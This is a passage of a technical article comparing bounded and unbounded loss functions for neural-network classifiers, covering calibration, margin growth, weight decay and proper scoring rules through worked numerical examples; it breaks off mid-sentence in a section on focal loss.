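# Bounded and unbounded loss functions in neural-network classification: calibration, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial robustness

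## What are a bounded loss and a calibrated classifier?

A neural-network classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on examples whose correct class they know. A loss function gives each of the network's answers a number, low for a good answer and high for a bad one, and training adjusts the network to lower the average of these numbers. Most classifiers learn with a loss function called cross-entropy, which grows without limit as the probability that the network gives to the correct class falls to zero. Several other loss functions never exceed a fixed value, and researchers call them bounded losses.

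The difference matters partly because many people use a classifier's probability as well as its top answer. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure, and a diagnosis system, which should pass doubtful cases to a doctor. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match the rate at which it is right. Critics of cross-entropy blame it for poor calibration and several other faults in neural networks.

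### From an image to a gradient step

A neural network that sorts photographs into cat, dog and horse applies a long chain of multiplications and simple non-linear functions to the pixel values. Training adjusts the coefficients in that chain, which are called weights. The network outputs three raw scores, called logits, one per class. For a picture of a dog, the logits might be 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse.

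Logits can be any real numbers, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Here the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, here cat, and its confidence is that probability, 0.665. From here on, p stands for the probability of the correct class, which is 0.245 in this example.

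The prediction for this picture is wrong, and training has to find which changes to the weights would improve it. Counting mistakes doesn't show this, because a tiny change in the weights almost always leaves the count the same. Training therefore uses a loss that changes smoothly with the weights. One such loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where log is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. For this picture, the cross-entropy is 1.41.

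The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each logit. For cross-entropy, it is the softmax probabilities minus the one-hot label, a list with 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else. For the dog picture, that gives 0.665 for cat, −0.755 for dog and 0.090 for horse. A gradient step moves against the slope, so we subtract the gradient from the logits, which become 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090. Softmax then gives dog a probability of 0.551, and the loss falls to 0.60.

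In a real network, training changes the logits only by changing the weights. The training program uses the chain rule to compute the gradient for each weight, working back through the layers, and then shifts each weight a little. It repeats this for each batch of examples, and usually goes through the whole training set many times.

### Five losses and their largest values

*Generative Cross-Entropy* (Zhan, Zhou and Shen, 2026) compares a new loss with five standard ones, which cover most of the debate. The five are cross-entropy; mean absolute error (MAE), which sums the absolute differences between the softmax probabilities and the one-hot label; the Brier loss, which sums the squares of those differences; generalised cross-entropy (GCE), which has an adjustable exponent q; and focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as p rises. The values below are for two classes,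 with q = 0.7 in GCE and γ = 2 in focal loss.

| Loss | Formula | Maximum | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p | none | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| Focal loss | −(1 − p)^γ log p | none | 0.000001 | 0.17 | 4.5 | 13.8 |
| Brier loss | sum of squared gaps; 2(1 − p)² for two classes | 2 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.0 |
| MAE | 2(1 − p) | 2 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
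| GCE | (1 − p^q)/q | 1/q, here 1.43 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

Cross-entropy triples between p = 0.01 and p = 0.000001, and each further division of p by ten adds 2.3. The three bounded losses hardly change over the same range. Focal loss, often listed as an alternative to cross-entropy, is also unbounded. Its extra factor makes the loss ten thousand times smaller at p = 0.99, where the example is well classified, but has almost no effect when p is close to zero.

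*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) puts cross-entropy, GCE and MAE in one family and traces cross-entropy, under its older name of logistic loss, back to the 1830s. When the exponent q in GCE is 1, the loss is 1 − p, which is half of MAE, and as q approaches zero, the loss approaches cross-entropy. Bounded losses can therefore behave very differently from one another. With q = 0.01, GCE has a maximum of 100, but at p = 0.000001 its value is 12.9, close to the 13.8 of cross-entropy, so a bound that high probably has little effect on training.

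*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) defines the Brier loss as a sum over all the classes, so with more than two classes it depends on how the network divides the probability not assigned to the correct class among the wrong ones. With 100 classes and p = 0.01, the loss is 1.96 if one wrong class takes all the remaining probability and 0.99 if the 99 wrong classes share it equally. Cross-entropy, MAE, GCE and focal loss depend only on p.

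A bounded loss limits how large the loss on one example can be, but that example can still dominate the average if the other losses are small. Take a batch of 100 examples in which 99 have p = 0.99 and one has p = 0.000001. That one example accounts for about 93% of the batch's total cross-entropy, 59% of its GCE and half of its MAE, but 99% of its Brier loss, because the Brier loss on the other 99 is so close to zero.

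Two other properties of a loss matter at least as much as its value when the network is confidently wrong. One is its slope when the network is confidently right, which determines whether training keeps raising confidence that is already high. The other is whether the loss is proper, which *V-ECE* (2026) defines as meaning that reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss. Both bounded and unbounded losses can have any combination of these two properties.

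### Bounded values, bounded gradients and bounded outputs

Papers in this area use "bounded" to describe the value of a loss, its gradient or the network's outputs. Readers often mistake a claim about one of these for a claim about another. Cross-entropy, for example, has a bounded gradient with respect to the logits even though its value is unbounded.

The length of the gradient never exceeds √2, or about 1.41. The entry for the correct class has size 1 − p, where p is the probability assigned to that class. The other entries are the probabilities of the wrong classes, which add up to 1 − p, so the sum of their squares is at most (1 − p)². The length of the whole gradient is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, so it is at most √2 × (1 − p). When p falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the loss rises from 13.8 to 20.7, but the gradient barely changes.

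Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, seem to contradict this when they write that the gradient of cross-entropy approaches infinity as the predicted probability approaches zero. They are measuring a different slope, the one with respect to p. It equals −1/p, which is indeed minus a million at p = 0.000001. But p barely responds to the logits when it is that small: its own slope with respect to the correct logit is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two slopes gives −(1 − p), and the infinity is gone. The slope in the logits is the one that the chain rule passes back to the weights. (The gradient in the weights can still be large, since the layers in between multiply it by factors of their own.)

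A function is Lipschitz if its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. By the calculation above, cross-entropy is Lipschitz in the logits with a constant of √2. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, use this property to prove a limit on how much a loss can change when a simpler matrix replaces a weight matrix. Their theorem requires bounded inputs and a Lipschitz loss, but the loss does not need a maximum. They state that common classification losses are Lipschitz.

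Limiting a network's outputs is different from choosing a bounded loss function. Softmax probabilities always lie between 0 and 1, while logits have no limits unless the designer imposes some. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes passing them through a bounded function just before the softmax. With two classes and both logits kept between −3 and 3, p stays between 0.0025 and 0.9975, and cross-entropy cannot exceed 6.0. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes that keeping the softmax above some positive constant has a similar effect; a floor of 0.001 would limit cross-entropy to 6.9. In both cases the function −log p is still unbounded, but its input is restricted. Limits on the logits also cap confidence from above. No bounded loss in the table does this, since MAE, the Brier loss and GCE all reach their lowest value on an example at p = 1.

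Whether a loss has a maximum can thus depend on where in the network one applies it. The square loss causes the most confusion. Some researchers drop the softmax and train on the squared distance between the network's raw outputs and a label code, such as 0 for the wrong class and 1 for the correct one. If the raw outputs are 10 for the wrong class and −10 for the correct one, this loss is 10² + 11² = 221. At 100 and −100 it is 20,201, and it has no upper limit. The Brier loss applies the same squaring after the softmax and stays just under 2 in both cases. The two losses also differ when the network classifies correctly. With −10 for the wrong class and 10 for the correct one, the Brier loss is practically zero, but the square loss on raw outputs is 181 because the outputs have overshot their targets. Papers do not always distinguish the two losses. Zhan and colleagues, for example, give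 the Brier formula but cite for it a 2020 study by Like Hui and Mikhail Belkin whose title mentions the square loss.

### Calibration and the expected calibration error

Guo and colleagues explain calibration with an example: of 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. The same must hold at every other level of confidence. If the network is right less often than its confidence implies it is overconfident, and if it is right more often it is underconfident. This definition looks only at the top class. Vasilev and D'yakonov (2023), in *Calibration of Neural Networks*, also give a stricter one, which asks the same of the probability for every class. (Statistical learning theory has a separate use of the word. There a loss is "calibrated" if driving it down to its minimum also drives down the number of mistakes.)

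A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still inaccurate. With ten equally common classes, a program that ignores its input and gives every class a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated, but it is right only a tenth of the time.

Real networks rarely repeat exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Within each bin one takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign. ECE is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions. Here are ten invented predictions in two bins:

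| Bin | Confidences | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.46, 0.48 | 0.45 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.80, 0.85, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.90 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The lower bin holds 40% of the predictions and contributes 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. The upper bin contributes 0.6 × 0.23 ≈ 0.14, so ECE is about 0.16, or 16%. The network's overall accuracy is 60% and its average confidence is 72%. The difference is only 12 points because slight underconfidence in the lower bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the upper one. ECE adds the absolute sizes of the weighted gaps, so they don't cancel. Published work commonly uses 15 bins rather than two. ECE remains the most common measure of calibration, although the usual way of estimating it is biased, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores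 for Classification* (2025) points out.

Guo and colleagues measured ECE on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%. A modern 110-layer network classified more accurately but had an ECE of 16.53%, nearly all of it due to overconfidence.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all of a trained network's logits by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Dividing the dog picture's logits of 2, 1 and 0 by T = 2 lowers the network's confidence in "cat" from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so predictions and accuracy do not change. On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

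Guo and colleagues found T by minimising cross-entropy on held-out examples, which the network had not seen in training. The loss blamed for the overconfidence could therefore also remove it, when only one number was being fitted and the data were fresh. This is evidence against blaming the formula alone. Liu, Rony and colleagues (2022) warn in *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* that the method can be sensitive to the choice of held-out data and works poorly when the inputs in use differ from those in training. A project with very few labelled examples may also have none to set aside.

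### Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not contain. A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include airplanes and birds, has no correct answer for a photograph of a house number, yet softmax still divides a total probability of 1 among the ten classes. According to *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), people commonly want a network to have high confidence close to the training data and low confidence away from it. The confidence of such a network can be used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Researchers measure how well this works by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, which is 50% for guessing.

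An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The alteration to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice. To find it, an attacker typically computes the gradient of the loss, as in training, but with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels to increase the loss. A network is robust to the extent that such small alterations do not change its answer.

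### The charge against cross-entropy

The main criticism of cross-entropy, as Liu and colleagues put it, is about what happens late in training. The loss on an example reaches zero only when p is exactly 1, and softmax cannot produce exactly 1 from finite logits. Training therefore never reaches the minimum and keeps pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 1, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Other critics argue that this has further consequences. The criticism then contains at least four separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

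According to the overconfidence claim, this endless push leaves networks more certain than they are accurate. Guo and colleagues describe the same mechanism. Once a network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, it can lower its loss further only by raising its confidence. This happens when p is close to 1 and cross-entropy is almost zero, whereas cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches 0. It therefore remains unclear whether a bounded loss would stop the push. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* links the overconfidence to cross-entropy combined with one-hot labels, which would make the labels part of the cause.

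The criticism that cross-entropy causes poor generalisation, meaning more mistakes on new data, concerns very low values of p, where the loss grows without bound. Training sets contain wrong labels, and a network that has learned the true pattern will give a wrongly labelled example a very low p. Wang and colleagues argue that cross-entropy puts too much weight on these examples, so the network fits the errors. Poor generalisation and overconfidence do not always occur together. In one of Guo and colleagues' training runs on CIFAR-100, the predicted probabilities got worse for a long stretch, as measured by cross-entropy on the test data, while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%.

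Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, attribute overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs to the size of the logits. They argue that the logit vector keeps growing in length during training, and that large logits mean high confidence whether or not the input resembles anything in the training set. In some of Zhan and colleagues' runs, for example, a network trained with cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 gave highly confident labels to photographs of house numbers. An alternative explanation is the design of the networks. Earlier work cited in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* found that networks built from ReLU units, a very common component that outputs zero for any negative input, almost always become highly confident far from the training data.

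The claim about adversarial weakness also depends on the size of the logits. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* proves that for a network flexible enough to fit anything, the logits that minimise cross-entropy are infinitely large, and it cites earlier experiments in which networks with smaller logits withstood attacks better. Its proposed method bounds the logits and keeps cross-entropy as the training loss.

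## Why does cross-entropy keep raising a network's confidence, and would a bounded loss stop it?

Liu and colleagues attribute the endless rise in confidence to the logarithm in cross-entropy. If a network classifies every training example correctly, doubling all the weights in its last layer reproduces the rise. Every logit doubles, so the predicted classes stay the same, but the margin (the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit) also doubles, and softmax turns a larger margin into a p closer to 1.

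The table shows the effect on two photographs of dogs. The network gets the first one right, with logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse. It gets the second one wrong, with 1 for dog, 2 for cat and 0 for horse.

| Logits multiplied by | p, first photograph | Cross-entropy | p, second photograph | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.41 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.867 | 0.14 | 0.117 | 2.14 |
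| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 10.00 |

Raising the multiplier always lowers the loss on the first photograph but never brings it to zero. Because the network classifies the whole training set correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the training loss too, and no finite weights minimize it. The loss on the second photograph, which the network misclassifies, rises by roughly 1 each time the multiplier rises by 1, but such a photograph can occur only in the test data.

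### How fast the logits grow

Larger weights would lower the loss, but that doesn't prove that training finds them. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it does for linear classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the inputs with no layers in between. They assumed linearly separable data, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, and plain gradient descent with small enough steps and no penalty on large weights. Under these assumptions, the weights after t steps are roughly log t times a fixed vector, the shortest one that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. With more than two classes, the same result holds for almost all separable datasets.

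An example's margin m grows logarithmically because the slope of cross-entropy is about e^(−m) when m is large. If m equals log t after t training steps, that slope is 1/t, which is also about how much log t grows per step. The growth therefore slows down but never stops. The training loss also falls like 1/t, so training can look finished while the norm of the weights is still growing.

The direction of the weight vector, which alone determines the predicted classes, also keeps changing, but even more slowly. The classifier can therefore keep getting more accurate on new data long after it classifies all the training data correctly. But if the limiting direction misclassifies even one example in a validation set (labelled data not used in training), the total cross-entropy on that set grows at least in proportion to log t.

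Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data, or epochs:

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

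The first eightfold increase in training added 6.7 to the length of the weights and the next tenfold increase added 7.2, which is roughly logarithmic growth. In deep networks, this growth has been observed but proved only in special cases, such as training a single layer while the others stay fixed. The optimiser also matters. On a small test problem, Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, reached zero training error, but its weights ended up pointing in a different direction from those found by gradient descent.

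In the CIFAR-100 run by Guo and colleagues mentioned earlier, loss and error diverged in the same way. The divergence began after epoch 250, when a tenfold cut in the step size had sharply lowered both. They concluded that the network trades the quality of its probabilities for accuracy.

In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and measured the test loss separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. After epoch 150 the average test loss rose entirely because of the misclassified images, while the loss on the others kept falling. The network was becoming more confident about both groups, much like the two photographs in the table above. It had reached 100% accuracy on the training set by epoch 300, yet over the next 50 epochs training still moved examples into the highest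 confidence bin.

Test loss can climb without limit partly because it is measured with cross-entropy, which has no maximum. The same network's Brier loss on a confidently misclassified test image is at most 2, so its average Brier loss levels off at twice the error rate as confidence approaches 1 on every image. For an error rate of 8.9%, that is about 0.18, however long training continues.

### Does the bound make a difference?

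Cross-entropy keeps raising a network's confidence because it is lowest at p = 1, which softmax never quite reaches with finite logits, so the minimum lies at infinity. MAE, the Brier loss and GCE are also lowest at p = 1, so switching to one of them would not bring the minimum within reach. The logarithm makes little difference near p = 1, where −log p is almost equal to 1 − p, which is half of MAE, a bounded loss. At p = 0.99, −log p is 0.01005 and 1 − p is 0.01.

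The losses can still differ in how fast the margins grow. The derivation that follows is original, not a result from the literature, and its model is deliberately crude. Suppose that there are two classes and that training adjusts a single number, the margin m. Then p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and for large m the shortfall 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−m). Each of the five losses therefore shrinks like c × e^(−am), where c is a constant and the exponent a depends on the loss:

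- Cross-entropy, GCE and half of MAE all approach 1 − p, so a = 1.
- The Brier loss squares 1 − p, so a = 2.
- Focal loss multiplies −log p by (1 − p)^γ, so a = γ + 1.

Gradient descent raises m in proportion to the downward slope of the loss, which is ac × e^(−am). Let t be the number of steps times the step size. For small steps this gives

dm/dt = ac × e^(−am).

Multiplying both sides by a × e^(am) turns the left side into the rate of change of e^(am), and the right side into the constant a²c. So e^(am) grows in a straight line, as a²c × t plus its starting value. Taking logarithms and leaving out the constants gives

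m ≈ (1/a) log t.

At t = 1,000,000, log t is 13.8, and the losses compare as follows:

| Loss | Maximum | a | Margin m | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 1 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| MAE | 2 | 1 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| GCE | 1/q | 1 | 13.8 | 0.999999 |
| Brier loss | 2 | 2 | 6.9 | 0.999 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | none | 3 | 4.6 | 0.99 |

The constants would add between 0.7 and 1.0 to the margins for MAE, the Brier loss and focal loss, which doesn't change the pattern. The exponents stay the same with more than two classes.

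In this model, a bounded loss doesn't stop confidence from growing, and whether a loss has a maximum doesn't predict how fast confidence grows. The bounded losses MAE and GCE push confident examples as far as cross-entropy does. The Brier loss, also bounded, halves the rate, but so would focal loss with γ = 1, which has no maximum. The rate depends on the slope of the loss when the network is already confidently right, and the height of the loss near p = 0 doesn't affect that slope.

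A theorem by Soudry and colleagues gives some independent support for this. It covers both logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes) and the exponential loss e^(−m), where m is the margin. On an example with a margin of −20, logistic loss is about 20 and exponential loss is about 485 million. Yet on separable data both lead to the same growth and final direction of the weights, because the two losses are nearly equal at large positive margins. The theorem also allows other exponents, which Soudry and colleagues set to 1 by rescaling the inputs. Undoing the rescaling gives the same factor of 1/a.

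The theorem does not cover MAE, the Brier loss or GCE, because it requires a loss whose slope does not approach zero on badly misclassified examples, and the slopes of these three do. Gradient descent on a bounded loss might therefore leave some training examples misclassified. The growth rates in the table apply only after the network has classified every training example correctly, and for the bounded losses they come only from the one-parameter model.

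Focal loss allows a test on real networks, because it nearly matches cross-entropy when p is close to zero and differs from it when p is close to 1. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights is the cross-entropy gradient times a factor

g = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ − 1) log p.

With γ = 2, g is about 1.2 at p = 0.1 and 0.0003 at p = 0.99. Focal loss therefore gives a slightly larger gradient than cross-entropy on a badly classified example and a gradient thousands of times smaller on a well-classified one. Near p = 1, g is approximately (γ + 1)(1 − p)^γ, which agrees with the exponent above. If γ is about 7 or more, g is already close to zero at p = 0.5, so training stalls before the network becomes confident.

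They trained the same 50-layer design with cross-entropy and with γ = 1, 2 and 3. Throughout training, the features from which the final layer computes the logits were longest with cross-entropy, followed by γ = 1, 2 and 3 in that order. The final layer's weights initially had a different order of length, but reached the same one between epochs 150 and 250. The derivation predicts this ranking. A bound can't explain it, because all four losses are unbounded. They tested only one design on one dataset, and measured lengths rather than growth rates.

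A second experiment in the same paper shows that focal loss keeps weights smaller than cross-entropy does, but it can't show the endless weight growth that occurs on separable data. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a linear model with two weights on artificial data, after flipping 10% of the labels. The model trained with cross-entropy had much larger weights than the one trained with focal loss with γ = 1, and it made almost all of its mistakes with a confidence above 90%, although both models had the same boundary between the classes. With so many flipped labels, no straight line separates the classes, so cross-entropy reaches its minimum at finite weights.

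### An unbounded loss with a finite minimum

The square loss on raw outputs is unbounded, but it reaches its minimum at finite outputs, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Doubling the weights of a network that has reached these targets increases the loss. MAE is bounded but has its minimum at infinity, so whether a loss is bounded does not determine whether its minimum lies at finite outputs.

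A finite minimum doesn't by itself give good probabilities. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small networks with this loss on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, then applied softmax to the outputs to get confidences. With ten classes, an output of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the other nine gives a confidence of e/(e + 9), or about 0.23. The networks classified nearly all the training images correctly with confidences near 0.23, so they were severely underconfident. The researchers attribute this to the loss not being proper. A simpler explanation is that softmax was applied only after training, since outputs of 1 and 0 would have matched the training labels if read directly.

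### Margins and calibration error

Growing margins affect calibration on the training data and on new data in opposite ways. Morosini and colleagues proved a limit on ECE that makes this clear. For a single example, score the prediction 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The gap between that score and the confidence is at most 1 − p. With K classes, 1 − p is in turn at most (K − 1) × e^(−m). ECE can't exceed the average gap, so

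ECE ≤ (K − 1) × the average of e^(−m).

This holds for any classifier that ends in a softmax, whichever loss trained it.

Once a network classifies the whole training set correctly, the accuracy in every bin is 1, so the training ECE is the average amount by which confidence falls short of 1. Raising the margins then improves calibration on the training set, even if the network has memorised it. With ten classes and a margin of at least 10 on every training example, the training ECE is below 0.05%.

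On test data the limit quickly stops being useful, because misclassified examples have negative margins. If one test image in 100 has a margin of −5, that image alone brings the average of e^(−m) to about 1.5. With ten classes, the limit on ECE is then above 13, although ECE can never exceed 1. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their limit can exceed 1 and don't claim that it is tight. The limit does show why training ECE is a poor guide to test ECE.

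They also linked ECE to sharpness, the curvature of the training loss along the direction in weight space where it curves most. The same average of e^(−m) limits sharpness, provided that the logits do not change too much with the weights. In small networks on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between sharpness and training ECE ranged from 0.63 to 0.92 across five optimisers. On test data, the correlation was above 0.95 for three of the optimisers, but only 0.15 for AdamW and slightly negative for Muon, a recent optimiser that rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally.

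Morosini and colleagues use Muon as their main example of the gap between training and test calibration. A 20-layer network trained with Muon and cross-entropy had an ECE of 0.3% on the CIFAR-10 training set and 6.5% on the test set. They attribute this gap to the unusually large training margins that Muon produces. But the problem isn't particular to Muon, because plain stochastic gradient descent did no better, with a training ECE of almost zero and a test ECE of 8.1%. SAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, reached a test ECE of 2.0%. The loss was cross-entropy in every case, so the choice of optimiser alone changed the test ECE up to fourfold. Some of that difference may reflect accuracy, which was 75% with stochastic gradient descent and 85% with SAM.

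Their remedy, CalMO, keeps cross-entropy and adds two penalties. One discourages predictions that change when an attacker slightly alters the image, and the other discourages margins that vary steeply with the pixels. With Muon, the test ECE fell from 6.5% to 1.9%, and neither penalty alone achieved much of that reduction. With SAM, it fell from 2.0% to 1.7%, which is less than the variation between runs. Reducing overconfidence evidently doesn't require a bounded loss, at least at this scale. Each figure comes from three runs of a small network trained for only 10,000 steps on tiny images, and the paper lists its narrow range of experiments as a limitation.

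### Weight decay and early stopping

Most real training limits the growth of the weights, which the theory leaves unrestricted. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The minimum then moves from infinity to a finite point, where the benefit of increasing the margin slightly further is balanced by the increase in the penalty.

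In the one-parameter model, adding weight decay as a penalty of 0.0005m² stops the margin from growing under all four losses. The margin settles at about 5.2 for cross-entropy (confidence 0.995), 5.8 for MAE (0.997), 3.5 for the Brier loss (0.97) and 2.3 for focal loss with γ = 2 (0.91). The exponent still largely determines where the margin settles, and the bounded MAE again produces higher confidence than cross-entropy.

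Guo and colleagues varied weight decay in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. Calibration kept improving as they increased it well beyond the amount that gave the best accuracy, so tuning weight decay for accuracy alone will tend to leave it too low for good calibration. They also found that deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, but said they could not claim that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

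Early stopping, which ends training before the margins have grown very large, more clearly sacrifices accuracy for calibration. From their 350-epoch run with cross-entropy, Mukhoti and colleagues picked the epoch with the lowest ECE on validation data. At that epoch, the 151st, the network had a test ECE of 1.69% and misclassified 7.34% of the test images. At the end of the run, the ECE was 4.35% and the error 4.95%. Stopping early therefore cut the calibration error by more than half but led to almost 50% more mistakes. Validation loss can also rise while the classifier is still improving, so Soudry and colleagues advise against using it to decide when to stop.

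Their formula for the weights also suggests a way round this trade-off. Late in training the weights are close to log t times a fixed vector, so further training mostly multiplies the logits by a slowly growing number. Temperature scaling can undo most of that growth. An engineer with enough held-out data can therefore train until the error stops falling and correct the scale afterwards. The choice of weight decay may also matter less after this correction. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) found, in a simplified theoretical setting, that temperature scaling gave very similar calibration whether the penalty was tuned for the lowest loss or the lowest error.

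## Which bounded losses still reward truthful probabilities?

Suppose that many photographs are so blurred that they look the same, but 70% of them show a dog and 30% show a cat. A classifier would be right most often by always answering "dog", but a well-calibrated one would also give "dog" a probability of 0.7. Whether training moves a network towards 0.7 depends on the loss, and knowing whether the loss is bounded isn't enough to tell.

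### Proper and strictly proper losses

Let η be the true probability of class A, here 0.7 for "dog", and let r be the probability the network reports for it. The expected loss of the report is η times the loss when the answer is A, plus (1 − η) times the loss when it is B. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) defines a loss as proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one.

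For cross-entropy with two classes, the expected loss is −η log r − (1 − η) log(1 − r). Its slope in r is

(r − η) / (r(1 − r)),

which is negative when r is below η and positive when r is above it. The expected loss therefore has a single lowest point, at r = η, and cross-entropy is strictly proper.

For the Brier loss, which is 2(1 − r)² if the answer is A and 2r² if it is B, expanding the squares gives

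2η(1 − r)² + 2(1 − η)r² = 2(r − η)² + 2η(1 − η).

The last term doesn't depend on the report r, and the term before it is zero only when r = η. So the Brier loss is also strictly proper, even though it never exceeds 2.

The spherical loss is also bounded and strictly proper. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* defines it as −p divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. Adding 1 shifts its range to 0 to 1 without changing anything else. With two classes and p = 0.01, for example, the shifted loss is about 0.99.

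A geometric proof shows that the spherical loss rewards truthful probabilities for any number of classes. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) writes the expected loss as minus the inner product of the list of true probabilities and the reported list rescaled to length 1. That product equals the length of the true list times the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the expected loss is lowest when they point in the same direction. Two lists of probabilities that point in the same direction must be identical, because each adds up to 1.

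### The best report when the true probability is 0.7

The report with the lowest expected loss differs widely between the losses:

| Loss | Maximum | Best report when η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 0.70 |
| Brier loss | 2 | 0.70 |
| Spherical loss, plus 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| MAE | 2 | 1.00 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | none | 0.58 |

Under MAE, the expected loss is 0.7 × 2(1 − r) + 0.3 × 2r = 1.4 − 0.8r. It decreases linearly until r = 1, so the best report is complete certainty. The same is true for any η above 0.5. An input with a 51% chance of showing a dog therefore gets the same best report as one with a 99% chance, and no later correction of the probabilities could separate them.

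For GCE, setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives 0.7 × r^(q − 1) = 0.3 × (1 − r)^(q − 1), or

r / (1 − r) = (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/(1 − q)).

With q = 0.7, the exponent is 3.33, which turns true odds of 2.33 to 1 into reported odds of 16.8 to 1, a probability of 0.94.

Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, studied a loss with a parameter α that is equivalent to GCE, with α = 1/(1 − q). They showed that, for any number of classes, the best report is proportional to the true probabilities raised to the power α. This report is truthful only at α = 1, where the loss is cross-entropy. With q = 0.7 and true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the best report is roughly 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04.

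*A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) shows that, with two classes, the best logit is α times the logarithm of the true odds. GCE with q = 0.7 therefore has the same effect on the best report as temperature scaling with T = 0.3. Unlike the distortion from MAE, this distortion is reversible. If a network had reached the best report on every input, dividing its logits by 3.33 would recover the true probabilities.

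Within the GCE family, a lower maximum always means a less truthful best report:

| q | Maximum | Best report when η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.702 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.9998 |
| 1 (half of MAE) | 1 | 1 |

People who choose GCE or MAE usually do so to resist wrong labels, and for that purpose they may not need truthful probabilities.

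### Focal loss and underconfidence

Focal loss is unbounded, yet its best report is too cautious. The slope of −(1 − r)^γ log r is −g(r)/r, where g is the factor by which focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy gradient. The expected loss is lowest where

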